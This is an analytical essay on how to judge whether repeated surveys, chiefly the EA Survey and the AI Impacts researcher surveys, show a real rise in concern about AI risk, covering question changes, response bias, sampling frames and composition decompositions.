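# Repeated surveys as evidence of changing concern about AI risk

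## What a survey must show before a rise in concern counts as real

The claim that concern about AI risk has grown usually rests on comparing survey results from different years. AI risk here means the chance that advanced artificial intelligence does harm on the largest scale, up to human extinction. Since the mid-2010s, several organisations have repeatedly asked the same kinds of people about it. A higher number in a later year sometimes means that people have changed their minds, but Evan (1959) pointed out in *Cohort Analysis of Survey Data* that a trend between two surveys can also come from a change in who makes up the population, or from both at once. A change in the question can also produce a trend.

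Most of the numbers come from a few survey series. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has run the recent waves of the EA Survey, an opt-in questionnaire for people who identify with effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time). Its ratings of different causes go back to 2015. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI ("the researcher survey") since 2016 among people who publish at leading AI venues. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has questioned a standing group of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Smaller polls go out at irregular intervals to readers of effective altruism's online forum and to invited leaders of the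 movement. Polling firms such as Gallup and YouGov question the general public, each with its own wording and starting date.

### Three meanings of concern

A respondent who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% has given a risk estimate. In one version of the question in the researcher survey, respondents type in the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. A priority rating expresses how much effort a respondent thinks a cause should get. In the EA Survey, respondents rate each cause on a five-step scale from no resources at all to top priority. Salience is whether an issue comes to mind unprompted. Pollsters measure it by asking an open question, such as what the biggest problem facing the country is, and counting how many people name AI.

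Perceived risk, priority and salience can move in different directions. Suppose a pollster questions 100 engineers in two successive years. In the first year, they put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% on average, 40 of them want more money for safety work, and 3 mention AI when asked for the world's most pressing problems. Over the following months, some safety techniques work better than the engineers had feared, funding for them stays short, and AI products fill the news. In the second year, the average estimate is 6%, 60 engineers want more money, and 20 mention AI. Concern has risen in priority and salience but fallen in perceived risk. These answers are consistent, because a problem that looks more solvable can be both less frightening and a better use of money. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a milder case among researchers.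 The share giving at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes fell from 48% to 38% between 2022 and 2023, while the share wanting more safety research rose from 68% to 70%.

Some priority ratings are also relative to a baseline that can change between waves. Respondents to the researcher survey say how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with how much it does now. If budgets doubled between two waves, a researcher whose views had not changed could switch from "more" to "about the same".

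A rise in ratings of "concern" would leave open whether anyone's estimate of the risk had changed. The 2023 researcher survey asked about eleven scenarios, from deepfakes to badly specified goals in a powerful system, with answers ranging from "no concern" to "extreme concern". A high rating might mean that the respondent thinks the scenario is likely, disastrous, or both, and Grace and colleagues say that their results cannot separate these possibilities.

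### Who could answer, and who did

The population of a survey is the set of people the organisers want to learn about. The sampling frame is the list or channel through which those people could receive an invitation, and the response rate is the share of those invited who reply. For the 2023 researcher survey, the population was everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six top AI venues. Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names, found email addresses for 20,066 of them, lost 1,607 to bounced or failed messages, and received 2,778 replies from the 18,459 addresses that worked, which is the 15% response rate in their paper. As a share of the original names it would be just under 13%, so comparing the rates of two surveys requires checking their denominators. The EA Survey has no denominator because it is open to anyone who identifies with the movement and comes across it, and nobody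 can count the people who might have replied.

A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who answer differ in opinion from those who don't. The size of this error, called nonresponse bias, is the share of invited people who didn't answer multiplied by the difference in average opinion between the two groups. If 15% reply with an average risk estimate of 9%, and the other 85% would have averaged 5%, the survey overstates the true average by 0.85 × 4, or 3.4 percentage points. If the error is 3.4 points in every wave, the survey still measures the trend correctly. But if AI becomes a heated subject between waves and worried people become keener to reply, the error changes and distorts the trend. Readers can't detect this from the response rate alone.

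Differences between populations can be much larger than any change over time. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event, using a question adapted from the 2023 researcher survey. The audience's median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range, roughly ten times the researchers' median of 5% a little over two years earlier. Several differences between the surveys could explain the gap without a rise in concern, and the paper notes most of them: the audience was a different population and had chosen to attend, the question had an added qualification, and respondents picked a range, whereas the researchers typed a number. AI had also advanced considerably between the surveys. The two medians are not enough to determine how much each of these factors contributed.

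The researcher survey is a repeated cross-section, which asks a new set of people the same questions each time. The UK Data Service's *Analysing change over time* gives the example of the British Social Attitudes Survey, which has run in most years since 1983 with a new sample each round. A panel surveys the same people each time. One example is Understanding Society, which has followed about 40,000 British households since 2009, and LEAP uses the same approach. The EA Survey is closer to a repeated cross-section, though one person can answer several waves.

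*Longitudinal Surveys* (Datta, O'Muircheartaigh and Scherpf, 2020) describes the difference between panels and repeated cross-sections in terms of gross and net change. Suppose that over a year 30 people in every 100 become more worried about AI and 25 become less worried. A panel can detect all 55 changes, while a repeated cross-section can show only the net rise of 5, and can't show whether it came from people changing their minds or from newcomers replacing less worried people. But panel members drop out, and if the bored or unworried leave first, average concern can rise without anyone changing their view. A panel also continues to represent the population it was originally drawn from. The American youth survey that began in 1997 represents people born between 1980 and 1984 who lived in the United States in 1997, however long it runs. Similarly, a panel of AI experts provides little information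 about researchers who enter the field after recruitment, unless the organisers add new members.

### Splitting a change in an average

Vaupel and Canudas Romo (2002), in *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components*, list three ways to account for a change in a population's average: the data are wrong, the characteristic itself has changed, or the make-up of the population has. Demographers have long had arithmetic for telling the last two apart. A country can have a higher death rate than its neighbour simply because it has more old people, and Kitagawa's method of 1955, which Paglino (2026) summarises in *The groupwise decomposition*, splits such a gap into a part due to death rates at each age and a part due to the age structure. The same arithmetic works for opinions. Sort the respondents into groups g, for instance by how involved they are in a community.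 Then, between two waves:

change in the overall mean = Σ (average share of g × change in mean of g) + Σ (average mean of g × change in share of g) + measurement effects + sampling error

"Average" means the midpoint of the two waves. The first sum is the change within groups, and the second is the composition effect, the part that comes from a different mix of respondents. A measurement effect is a change that comes from different wording, answer options, question order or calculation. von Brasch, Grini and colleagues (2021), in *An exact additive decomposition of the weighted arithmetic mean*, trace the two sums to a paper by Bennet from 1920. They use midpoints because these leave no remainder. If a group's share goes from s₁ to s₂ and its mean from m₁ to m₂, its contribution to the overall mean changes by

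s₂m₂ − s₁m₁ = ½(s₁ + s₂)(m₂ − m₁) + ½(m₁ + m₂)(s₂ − s₁)

and multiplying out the right-hand side gives back the left exactly.

Here is an invented case with a priority rating from 1 to 5.

| Group | Share, wave 1 | Mean, wave 1 | Share, wave 2 | Mean, wave 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly engaged | 40% | 4.0 | 60% | 4.1 |
| Less engaged | 60% | 3.0 | 40% | 3.1 |
| Everyone | 100% | 3.4 | 100% | 3.7 |

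The overall mean rose by 0.3. Each group has an average share of one half and a rise of 0.1, so the change within groups is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1. The composition effect is 4.05 × 0.2 for the highly engaged and 3.05 × (−0.2) for the rest, which is 0.81 − 0.61 = 0.2. Two-thirds of the rise therefore comes from a change in who responded, and only one-third from greater concern within the groups.

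The 0.81 means nothing on its own because, as von Brasch and colleagues point out, this formula gives a positive composition term to any group whose share grows, however low its average. A common fix is to subtract the overall mean (3.55 at the midpoint here) from each group's mean, which gives +0.1 for each group and the same total of 0.2. But the reference point is arbitrary, and only the total stays the same whichever one is used.

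The last two terms of the formula are harder to isolate. When an analyst fills in the two sums with survey figures, they already add up to the whole observed change, so they include any measurement effect or sampling error. Suppose the organisers relabelled an answer option before the second wave, and the new label raised everyone's answer by 0.1. The entire within-group change in the example would then be an artefact, and no one would have changed their mind. With 400 respondents per wave, and answers that typically lie about a point from their group's mean, chance in who was sampled could also easily shift the within-group figure by 0.14 in either direction, which is more than the observed 0.1.

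The split detects only shifts between groups that the survey records, so a shift in some unrecorded trait will look like a change of opinion. It works for means and percentages (a percentage is a mean of zeros and ones) but not for medians, which the reports on the researcher survey often give. A composition effect can also reflect a real change. If a community has gained many worried members and lost many calm ones, its average concern has risen, even if no individual's opinion has changed. If the community is the same and only the set of people who answered has changed, its average concern has not risen. The formula gives the same figure in both cases, and telling them apart takes outside evidence about the population.

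### The order of checks

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists selection and framing effects among the known biases of expert surveys. It makes sense to look for faults that can void a comparison before estimating anything, since reweighting respondents cannot make two waves comparable if their questions differed.

1. Is it the same question? The median researcher gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome in both 2016 and 2022, but AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* notes that Zhang and colleagues got 2% with a similar question. Their survey dates from 2019, and anyone who slots it into the series will find a dip and a recovery that may never have happened. The wording to compare is the one that respondents saw. An update to *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the expert panel, records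 that the Forecasting Research Institute had presented one result as a plain probability of rapid AI progress, when the experts had in fact predicted what share of the panel would later say that such progress had occurred.

2. Is it the same calculation? Part of the researcher survey concerns the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For the 2022 wave, the first report put a 50% chance of it at 2059 and the later journal paper at 2060. With 2061 as the figure for 2016, the forecast moved by two years or by one, depending on which publication a reader picks up.

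3. Is it the same frame? In 2022 the researcher survey drew on two conferences and in 2023 on six venues. The remedy is to cut the later wave down to the earlier frame and see whether the result holds, and Grace and colleagues did this, finding that respondents from the original two conferences had very similar opinions to the full sample.

4. Is it the same mix of respondents? A constant frame can still yield different people, and this is where the decomposition comes in.

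5. Is the difference larger than sampling error? The number to use is how many people answered the question at hand, which can be far below the headline total. Only 149 of the 738 respondents in 2022 contributed to the main extinction question, against 1,321 in 2023. For a share near one half, a gap of about 8 points between these waves could be chance. Even this margin assumes a random draw from the population, so for an opt-in survey it is a minimum.

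6. Do the dates fit the explanation? A wave belongs to the weeks in which people answered. Researchers answered between June and August 2022 and again in October 2023, with the launch of ChatGPT in between, so ChatGPT is at least a candidate cause of a change. The journal paper on both waves appeared in October 2025, and the results of the December 2024 wave only in September 2026. Nothing that happened in 2025 or 2026 can explain any of those answers.

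## Building the EA Survey series on AI risk

The EA Survey has asked about causes in every wave since the first, in 2014, which makes it the longest record of how one community ranks AI risk against other problems. Comparing the waves takes some work because the type of question, the list of causes and the published statistics have varied. In the table below, labels in quotation marks are the ones respondents saw, and the others are shorthand from the write-ups.

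| Wave | When people answered | Answers on causes | Type of question | Label for AI risk | AI result given in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | From May 2014 | 813 people in the analysis | Support for each cause, yes or no | "Existential risk (artificial intelligence)" | 332 supporters (41%) |
| 2015 | From November 2015 | At most 2,352 | Five-point rating | AI | None; top priority for at most 9.4% |
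| 2017 | April to June 2017 | About 1,470 | Five-point rating | AI | Top priority for 237 (16%) |
| 2018 | From May 2018 | 2,455 | Five-point rating | AI risk | Top priority for 22.6% of men, 9.3% of women |
| 2019 | Before December 2019 | 2,033 | Five-point rating | AI risk | Third by number of top-priority answers |
| 2019 | Same survey | 2,024 | Forced choice of one among five groups | Part of "Long Term Future / Catastrophic and Existential Risk Reduction" | 40.8% for the whole group |
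| 2020 | Results in July 2021 | Not stated in the text | Five-point rating | "Reducing risks from artificial intelligence" | Joint second on average |
| 2022 | November to December 2022 | 2,964 to 3,143 per cause | Five-point rating | AI risk | Among the top three on average |
| 2023 supplement | December 2023 to January 2024 | About 600 | Percentage split over six groups | AI risk | 23.2% of resources |
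| 2024 | From December 2024 | 1,795 to 1,877 per cause | Five-point rating, plus a percentage split over four groups | AI risks | Top priority for 35% |

The last column omits the average AI rating, which most people would look for first. The text of the write-ups describes it only in words, though the 2019 and 2020 write-ups also include tables of average ratings. For other years, readers have to measure it off a chart or, for 2017, calculate it from the anonymised answers that the organisers put online.

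The 2024 wave is the latest. A reader commenting on Ballan's summary of its results, *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, asks why there was no 2025 survey.

### Reading the early waves

The 2014 wave can't be part of a trend. In *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, Hurford, Reese and colleagues counted how many people supported each of ten causes, and respondents could support as many as they liked. AI had 332 supporters and poverty had 579. Supporting a cause is a much weaker statement than calling it the top priority, so a line from 41% in 2014 to 35% in 2024 would show a fall where there was probably a large rise.

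From 2015 on, respondents rated each cause on a five-point scale. The summary in *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists*, by .impact (later Rethink Charity), reports that 37% called poverty the top priority, followed by 9.4% for cause prioritisation, meaning research into which problems deserve attention. The summary gives no figure for AI, but AI ranked below cause prioritisation, so its share was at most 9.4%. That limit is a share of everyone sampled, whereas some other percentages in the summary are shares of those who answered the question. If a quarter of the sample skipped the question on causes, the limit would be 12.5% of those who answered.

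McCormick (2017) reports in *EA Survey 2017 Series* that 601 people (nearly 41%) named poverty as the top priority and about 16% named AI. She also reports that the share wanting no resources for AI had dropped from about 16% to 6% since the 2014 and 2015 surveys. The 2014 question had no such option, so the 16% must come from 2015. This is the only change in AI ratings between 2015 and 2017 for which the text gives both figures.

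The first charts in that post had cut-off axes, and the corrected version showed near-top answers under the top-priority heading. One reader concluded from the mislabelled chart that around 800 people had put the long-run future first, counting AI and other far-future risks together. The correct counts were 237 for AI and 150 for other far-future risks, and their total of 387 was well below the 601 for poverty.

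Percentages in the text also need checking. McCormick calls poverty the most common near-top priority, at about 14%. But she also reports that AI was a top or near-top priority for 62.7% of respondents in the San Francisco Bay Area and 44.6% of the rest. The Bay Area supplied only 3.7% of the sample, so the overall share was about 45%. Since 16% called AI the top priority, about 29% must have rated it near-top, twice the figure for poverty. The 14% is probably a share of all near-top answers, with most people giving several. The same confusion could arise with 2019, when the chart of top priorities in Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series* showed each cause's share of all top-priority answers, whereas the 2017 figure of 16% is a share of people.

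### Three ways of asking

The five-point rating runs from no resources to "the top priority". The three options in between are some resources without being a priority, significant resources but less than the top priorities, and near-top priority. The organisers score the answers from 1 to 5 and average them.

In 2019, the organisers added a forced-choice question to the survey. Respondents could pick only one of five options: global poverty, animal welfare, meta (work on building and steering the movement itself), the long-term future, and other. The question was meant to address a problem that Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* had described as "splitting the vote". The rating question listed AI, biosecurity (preventing pandemics, including engineered ones), nuclear security and other existential risks separately, so people who cared about the long-term future divided their top-priority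 answers among four items, while those who cared about global poverty had a single item to choose.

The two questions in 2019 put different causes first, though nearly the same respondents answered both. Global poverty had the most top-priority ratings, followed by climate change and then AI. In the forced choice, the long-term future came first with 40.8%, a figure that combines support for AI with support for other causes. The long-term future was the choice of 85% of those who had rated AI a top priority, but also of 55% of those who had done so for biosecurity and 46% of those who had done so for climate change. The change of question accounts for almost all of the apparent rise in concern about AI from 16% in 2017 to 40.8% in 2019.

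The third type asks respondents to divide 100% of the movement's resources among groups of causes. In the 2023 supplement, described by Elsey and Moss (2024), in *EA Survey*, the average split was:

- global health and development, 29.7%
- AI risk, 23.2%
- farmed animal welfare, 18.7%
- other existential risks, 16.0%
- wild animal welfare, 5.1%
- other causes, 7.3%

These add to 100, with AI 6.5 points behind global health, although the two were nearly level in the ratings a year earlier. Elsey and Moss also estimate that about half of respondents would give global health their largest or joint-largest share, compared with 37% for AI. Some of the gap may exist because the other existential risks had their own category. The supplement also had only about 600 respondents. Still, people can rate two causes equally and give one more money.

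### Why most causes could rise at once

The rating question lets respondents raise their ratings for every cause at once. Suppose someone rates poverty 4, AI 3 and climate change 3. Two years later the movement has more money, and the same person rates them 5, 4 and 4. AI's rating has risen by a full point, which would be a huge change in an average on this scale, but its position relative to the other causes hasn't changed. If asked for a percentage split, this person might have given the same answer both times.

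In 2018 and 2019, the organisers tried to limit people to one top priority by putting "Please choose one" next to that option. Even so, 403 of the 2,455 respondents in 2018 named more than one, as did 278 in 2019. The two write-ups give these shares as 16% and 16.5%, but the 2019 figure is a share of the 1,687 people who named at least one top priority. As a share of all 2,033 who answered, it is just under 14%. In 2024, the top-priority shares for AI, global health, animal welfare, biosecurity and mental health add up to 106%, before counting any other cause.

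According to the analysis of the 2024 wave, ratings of most causes rose between 2015 and 2020, and most peaked in the 2020 wave. Climate change, mental health, nuclear security, other existential risks and cause prioritisation all rose between 2018 and 2020 and were lower again by 2024. AI's rating rose over the same years, so part of its increase could reflect the general rise, whatever caused it. AI's ratings alone don't show how much of the increase came from a change in views about AI and how much from a greater willingness to give high ratings.

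It is unclear how many causes shared the rise in ratings to a "peak" in 2020. The organisers' 2021 write-up of the 2020 wave described a steady fall for global poverty since 2015 and fairly constant ratings for cause prioritisation and meta. Elsey and Moss saw large increases for biosecurity and nuclear security from 2020 to 2022, and smaller ones for several other causes, which is hard to reconcile with a peak in 2020. For nuclear security, the increase and the reported peak may be compatible if its rating rose until 2022 and then fell below its 2020 level. Anyone relying on the peak would need to check the charts for each cause.

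A change in the answer options may also have contributed. The lists for 2018 and 2019 included "Not considered / Not sure" alongside the five steps. The lists published for 2020 and 2022 have neither this option nor the words "Please choose one". If both were also dropped from the questionnaire itself, respondents in 2020 had less reason to hold back on top-priority answers without "Please choose one", and people who would previously have chosen "Not considered / Not sure" had to give a rating or skip the cause. Either change could shift many averages in the same wave even if no one's views had changed.

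The remedy is to look at AI's rank and its distance from other causes. For 2022, Elsey and Moss make this comparison person by person, using a measure called the probability of superiority. For each pair of causes, a respondent counts as 1 if they rated the first higher, 0 if they rated it lower, and ½ if they rated the two equally, and the measure is the average across respondents. A respondent who raises every rating by one step contributes the same as before, unless one of the causes was already at 5. AI, global poverty and biosecurity scored near 0.5 against each other, so none had a clear lead. Global poverty scored near 0.75 against mental health, which means that about three people favoured global poverty for every one who favoured mental health (with ties split evenly). Measuring a trend would require the same calculation for the other waves.

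Figures in the write-ups also allow a cruder comparison, based on the share of respondents who rated a cause top or near-top. Rethink Priorities puts this share at 31–48% for most causes, including AI, in 2018. Rethink Charity lists AI among five causes with at least 44% in 2019, and says that no cause except global poverty exceeded about 49%.

| Wave | AI, top or near-top | Global poverty, top or near-top | Poverty's lead, in points |
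|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | About 45% | Not in the text | |
| 2018 | 31–48% | 65% | 17–34 |
| 2019 | 44–49% | 62% | 13–18 |
| 2024 | About 70% | About 70% | About 0 |

AI gained more than 20 points between 2019 and 2024, of which chance could explain only about 3 with samples of this size. Global poverty gained about 8 points, so a rise shared by both causes could explain at most about a third of AI's gain. AI seems to have closed most of the gap between the 2020 wave, when global poverty still had a significantly higher average than any other cause, and the end of 2022, when the two were roughly level.

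The same figures imply that the share of respondents who gave AI one of the top two ratings rose by at most about 4 points between 2017 and 2019, and in 2019 climate change overtook AI in top-priority answers. Ballan describes AI's increase as steady since its inclusion in the survey, which may be true of the average rating. The average can rise without any change in the share giving the top two ratings if people who used to say AI should get no resources start to give it some, and the fall in "no resources" answers by 2017 suggests this happened.

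### The 2024 wave

About 1,850 people rated causes in the 2024 wave. AI risks tied with global health and poverty for first, each averaging just under 4, the score for a near-top priority. The shares below come from the text, and those marked "about" were either calculated from it by subtraction or already rounded there.

| Cause | Top priority | Near-top priority | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risks | 35% | About 35% | About 70% |
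| Global health and poverty | 30% | About 40% | About 70% |
| Biosecurity | 15% | 47% | 62% |
| Animal welfare | 21% | About 34% | About 55% |
| Climate change | Not in the text | Not in the text | 35% |
| Mental health | 5% | 14% | 19% |

AI ranks first only in the share of respondents who called it a top priority. The ranking of causes depends on the measure used. Biosecurity, for example, has a higher average than animal welfare but fewer top-priority answers, because nearly half of respondents rated it one step below the top. For every cause, at least half of respondents wanted it to receive significant resources or more, and some wanted it to receive none.

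Only the ratings for AI risks and animal welfare have risen since 2022. Biosecurity, which was close behind AI and global poverty that year, fell. AI's rise since 2022 is better evidence of a real shift in priorities than its rise before 2020, because it can't be explained by respondents rating every cause higher. If anything, they were rating causes lower. The size of the rise can only be read off the chart. The causes that fell are worth checking against the full analysis, because Ballan has climate change, mental health, nuclear security and cause prioritisation all at their lowest levels in 2024, while the full analysis reports this only for climate change and mental health.

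More engaged respondents rated AI higher than less engaged ones, so changes in who answered could explain some of the trend.

### A percentage split that adds to 106

The 2024 survey also asked respondents to divide the movement's resources among four groups. Ballan gives the averages as 35.0% for longtermist causes (those usually supported for the sake of the long-term future, here including global catastrophic risks), 36.6% for near-term causes focused on humans, 24.3% for near-term causes focused on animals, and 10.0% for everything else. The ratings can total more than 100% because people could name several top priorities. But these averages add to 105.9%, so there is an error somewhere, because if every respondent's answers add to 100%, the averages over the same respondents must too.

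The first three figures look sound. Highly engaged respondents gave 38.9% to longtermist causes and 29.6% to near-term human ones, while less engaged respondents gave 29.7% and 45.8%. If about 57% of the sample was highly engaged, these figures match the overall averages of 35.0% and 36.6%. The first three groups add up to 95.9%, which would leave 4.1% for other causes. The 10.0% for other causes may be an average over only the people who wrote something in that box. If about 41% of respondents did, the average over everyone would be 4.1%, and the total would be 100%. This is a guess, which the published text neither confirms nor rules out. Alternatively, the questionnaire may have accepted answers that didn't add up to 100%.

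The error makes little difference to a single reading, as scaling the four figures to total 100% would only lower the longtermist share from 35.0% to 33.0%. It matters more in a comparison with the 2023 supplement, where AI and other existential risks together received 39.2%, or 4 to 6 points more. That gap may not reflect a drop in support for the long-term future, because the 2023 respondents had six boxes, two of them for such risks, while the 2024 respondents had four, with one for everything longtermist. A person who spread resources evenly over the boxes would have given these causes 33% in 2023 and 25% in 2024. The 2024 split also has no separate figure for AI, so it can't show whether AI's share went up or down.

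### Where the series breaks

Some of the changes affect the AI item itself, and others affect what surrounds it.

- **2014 to 2015.** The yes-or-no question gave way to the five-point rating. Elsey and Moss note that the wording of some options differed slightly in 2015 and 2017 but, in their view, meant the same.
- **2017 to 2018.** The organisers replaced a single item for far-future causes other than AI with biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks. Mental health joined the list, politics left it, and environmentalism became climate change. AI kept its own item, but its rank after 2017 is a rank in a different field.
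- **2019.** The forced choice folded AI into the long-term future. No other wave in the table has this question.
- **2019 to 2020.** Movement building became an item separate from meta, and a "broad longtermism" item arrived for long-term causes other than existential risks. The item on improving rationality and decision-making went. The full label that Rethink Priorities gives for AI in 2020, "Reducing risks from artificial intelligence", is also wider than the 2014 one, which named existential risk. A respondent who worries about AI-driven unemployment could reasonably rate the newer item highly.
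- **2022 to 2024.** In 2022 the organisers computed a longtermist score, the average rating of AI, biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks, and a neartermist score, the average of global poverty and mental health. They did not rebuild either score in 2024, and they caution against using the new percentage split as a direct replacement.

The longtermist score would be a poor guide to how respondents rate AI, even if someone did rebuild it from the separate ratings. AI makes up a quarter of the score, so a rise of 0.4 in AI's average rating adds only 0.1, and an equal fall in biosecurity's cancels that. Between 2022 and 2024, the average rating rose for AI and fell for biosecurity.

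Elsey and Moss also found that 63.6% of respondents gave their highest rating to at least one longtermist cause and 46.8% to at least one neartermist cause, with 26% doing both. The count included five longtermist items and three neartermist ones. When people can give their highest rating to several causes, the camp with more items has more chances to receive one, which is the opposite of vote-splitting. Adding or removing an item could therefore change these percentages without any change in opinion.

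### Which stretches can be compared

The cleanest early comparison for AI is between 2018 and 2019, because both surveys had the same five options, the same prompt to choose one top priority and the same neighbouring existential-risk items. AI's standing hardly changed between those years. The surveys from 2020 to 2024 also kept the five steps and the separate AI item, so the average ratings for 2020, 2022 and 2024 form a usable series, provided that the reader takes them from the charts and tables and considers the gap between AI and global health as well as AI's own average.

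Joining these two periods is riskier because of the missing prompt and the missing "not sure" option. The best measure for joining them is the combined share of top and near-top answers. If the prompt disappeared, people who had limited themselves to one top priority would mostly have moved a second cause up from near-top, which leaves the combined share unchanged. Extending this measure back to 2017 requires somewhat more caution, since that year's value comes from regional figures. Top-priority shares are weaker evidence over the whole period. The share for AI rose from 16% in 2017 to 35% in 2024, and a looser instruction may have inflated the second figure. But the share for poverty fell from 41% to 30% under the same change, so the instruction can't explain why AI overtook poverty.

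The 2015 data show only roughly that at most about a tenth of those sampled made AI their top priority and about one in six wanted it to get nothing. The 2014 support count, the 2019 forced choice and the two percentage splits each describe one moment, and they cannot be added to the series of ratings or connected to one another as a trend.

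## Checking whether the people answering the EA Survey changed

The share of EA Survey respondents who rated AI a top or near-top priority rose by more than 20 percentage points between 2019 and 2024, which is more than chance and a general drift towards higher ratings can explain. But the later respondents may have been different kinds of people, because the survey's organisers recruit through whichever websites, newsletters and groups will share the link.

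### How respondents reach the survey

The *EA Survey 2017 Series* reports that, for the 2017 wave, the organisers contacted more than 300 people and groups who could post the survey link. They also emailed earlier respondents and encouraged everyone to share the survey. Each channel has its own tracked link, so the organisers can count the clicks from each one. They drop anyone who doesn't identify as an effective altruist. Whetstone and Hurford (2018) report in *EA Survey 2018 Series* that this excluded 315 people in 2018.

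The tracked links show how the main channels changed over three waves. The percentages are shares of all respondents, including the 8% in 2022 with no recorded source. 80,000 Hours is a careers-advice organisation within the movement.

| Channel | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA Newsletter | 35% | 10% | 6% |
| EA Forum | 12% | 20% | 29% |
| 80,000 Hours | 6% | 23% | 21% |
| Link from a friend or another respondent | 12% | 10% | 12% |
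| Email to earlier respondents | 5% | 11% | 8% |
| Local groups | 3% | 15% | 7% |

The newsletter went from the largest source of survey respondents to a minor one in four years. The organisers attribute much of this to timing, because many people read both the newsletter and the Forum and answer through whichever has the link first. So the respondents have probably changed less than the channels they came through.

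Rethink Priorities' *Demographics* breaks down the 2020 answers by channel. Of those who came through the Forum, 57% gave their highest or joint-highest rating to a longtermist cause (AI, biosecurity, nuclear security, other existential risks, or long-term causes in general). The figure was 50% for both the newsletter and 80,000 Hours, and 48% for shared links. Only Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge a tenth of their income, was much lower, at 25%, and it supplied just 37 respondents.

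These differences are too small for the change of channels to matter much. If each channel keeps its 2020 percentage, the 2018 mix of channels gives an overall figure of about 51% and the 2022 mix about 52%. This leaves out small channels with no counterpart in 2020. The calculation assumes that the people arriving through a given channel have stayed the same, which may be wrong. It also covers longtermist causes together, because the breakdown has no separate figure for AI.

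### No list to weight against

An election pollster who interviews too few young people can give each of them extra weight, because the census shows how many young people there are. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* explains that this doesn't work for the EA Survey because there is no census of effective altruists and no other benchmark, such as an election result, to check the sample against. Even the size of the community is uncertain, with estimates of active members ranging from about 4,700 to 13,000.

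The organisers could draw a random sample from a narrower list, such as Forum users, but the results would describe only the people on that list. They could also look for effective altruists in a random sample of the general public. When they surveyed about 6,000 Americans for another purpose, around 150 plausibly knew what effective altruism was, and no more than three seemed to have any real involvement. At that rate, finding 1,000 involved people would mean surveying at least two million.

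The *EA Survey 2017 Series* gives an invented example of how badly a sample could misrepresent the population. Suppose a blog has 500 effective altruist readers, all men, and 400 of them answer, while a Facebook group has 1,000 members, all women, and 100 of them answer. The sample is 80% male but the population is 33% male, and nobody could tell that from the sample alone. The same write-up found that respondents from different channels had different views on causes, so uneven recruitment can bias the results on AI.

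The organisers can look at people who almost didn't answer. Rethink Priorities reasoned that respondents who reply late, or who refuse to take part in future surveys, probably resemble those who never reply. It compared such groups within the 2020 wave.

| Group in 2020 | Average engagement, 1 to 5 | Longtermist cause rated highest |
|---|---|---|
| Not willing to take the next EA Survey | 3.0 | 46% |
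| Willing to take the next EA Survey only | 3.5 | 51% |
| Willing to take other surveys as well | 3.7 | 53% |
| Earliest quarter to start | 3.7 | 50% |
| Latest quarter to start | 3.4 | 51% |

Longtermist priorities did not vary with how late people answered, but they did vary with how willing people were to answer. The 46% comes from a group of 799 people, but judging by the totals, only about 360 of them answered the questions on causes, so chance could account for most of the 7-point gap between the least and the most willing.

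If the gap is real, it implies a modest bias. Informal polls of heavily involved audiences suggest that 30–50% of them take the survey. If the response rate is 40%, and longtermist support is 46% among non-respondents and 51% in the sample, the survey overstates support by 0.6 × 5, or 3 percentage points. This error would distort a trend only if it changed between waves.

Rethink Priorities also repeated the test among 743 highly engaged respondents who belonged to effective altruist groups. In this sample, the less willing respondents were no less longtermist than the rest, at 58% and 66% in the two less willing subgroups and 58% in both of the more willing ones. The less willing respondents in the full sample may therefore have been less longtermist mainly because they were less engaged, and the survey records engagement.

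### Reweighting by engagement

Since 2019, respondents have rated their engagement on a five-step scale. In Rethink Charity's wording, "considerable" engagement means, for example, attending an effective altruism conference or applying for career coaching, and "high" engagement might mean helping to lead a group or working at an effective altruist organisation. The organisers count these two steps as highly engaged and the three below them as less engaged.

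The highly engaged made up about 44% of respondents in 2019 and 55% in 2022. For 2020, the counts in Rethink Priorities' *Engagement* give 48%. The share for 2024 follows from the question on dividing resources. Highly engaged respondents gave 38.9% to longtermist causes and less engaged ones 29.7%, and the overall mean was about 35%. If p is the highly engaged share, then

38.9p + 29.7(1 − p) = 35.0, so p = 5.3 / 9.2 ≈ 0.58

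Suppose the next wave reaches more committed people and the highly engaged share rises to 70%, while both groups answer exactly as before. The mean for longtermist causes becomes 0.70 × 38.9 + 0.30 × 29.7 = 36.1%, a gain of 1.1 points. A newspaper might report that as a rise in support, even though no one changed their mind. The gain is small given the large change in who answered.

From 2019 to 2024, the highly engaged share of respondents rose by about 14 points. The last column uses the same arithmetic to show how much this rise adds to three measures if each group's answers stay fixed.

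| Measure, with the wave it comes from | Highly engaged | Less engaged | Added by the change in mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for longtermist causes, 2024 | 38.9% | 29.7% | 1.3 points |
| Only longtermist causes rated highest, 2022 | 47% | 26% | 2.9 points |
| A longtermist cause rated highest, ties included, 2020 | 58% | 43% | 2.1 points |

The organisers chart the ratings for AI alone by engagement but don't give the numbers in the text. The effect of the change in mix is 0.14 times the gap between the two groups. If highly engaged respondents were 30 points more likely to rate AI top or near-top, which would be a wide gap, the change in mix would add about 4 points. It couldn't account for a rise of 20 points, because the gap would have to exceed 140 points and the maximum is 100. Between 2022 and 2024 the highly engaged share rose by about 3 points, so even a gap of one full step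 on the rating scale would have raised AI's average by only 0.03.

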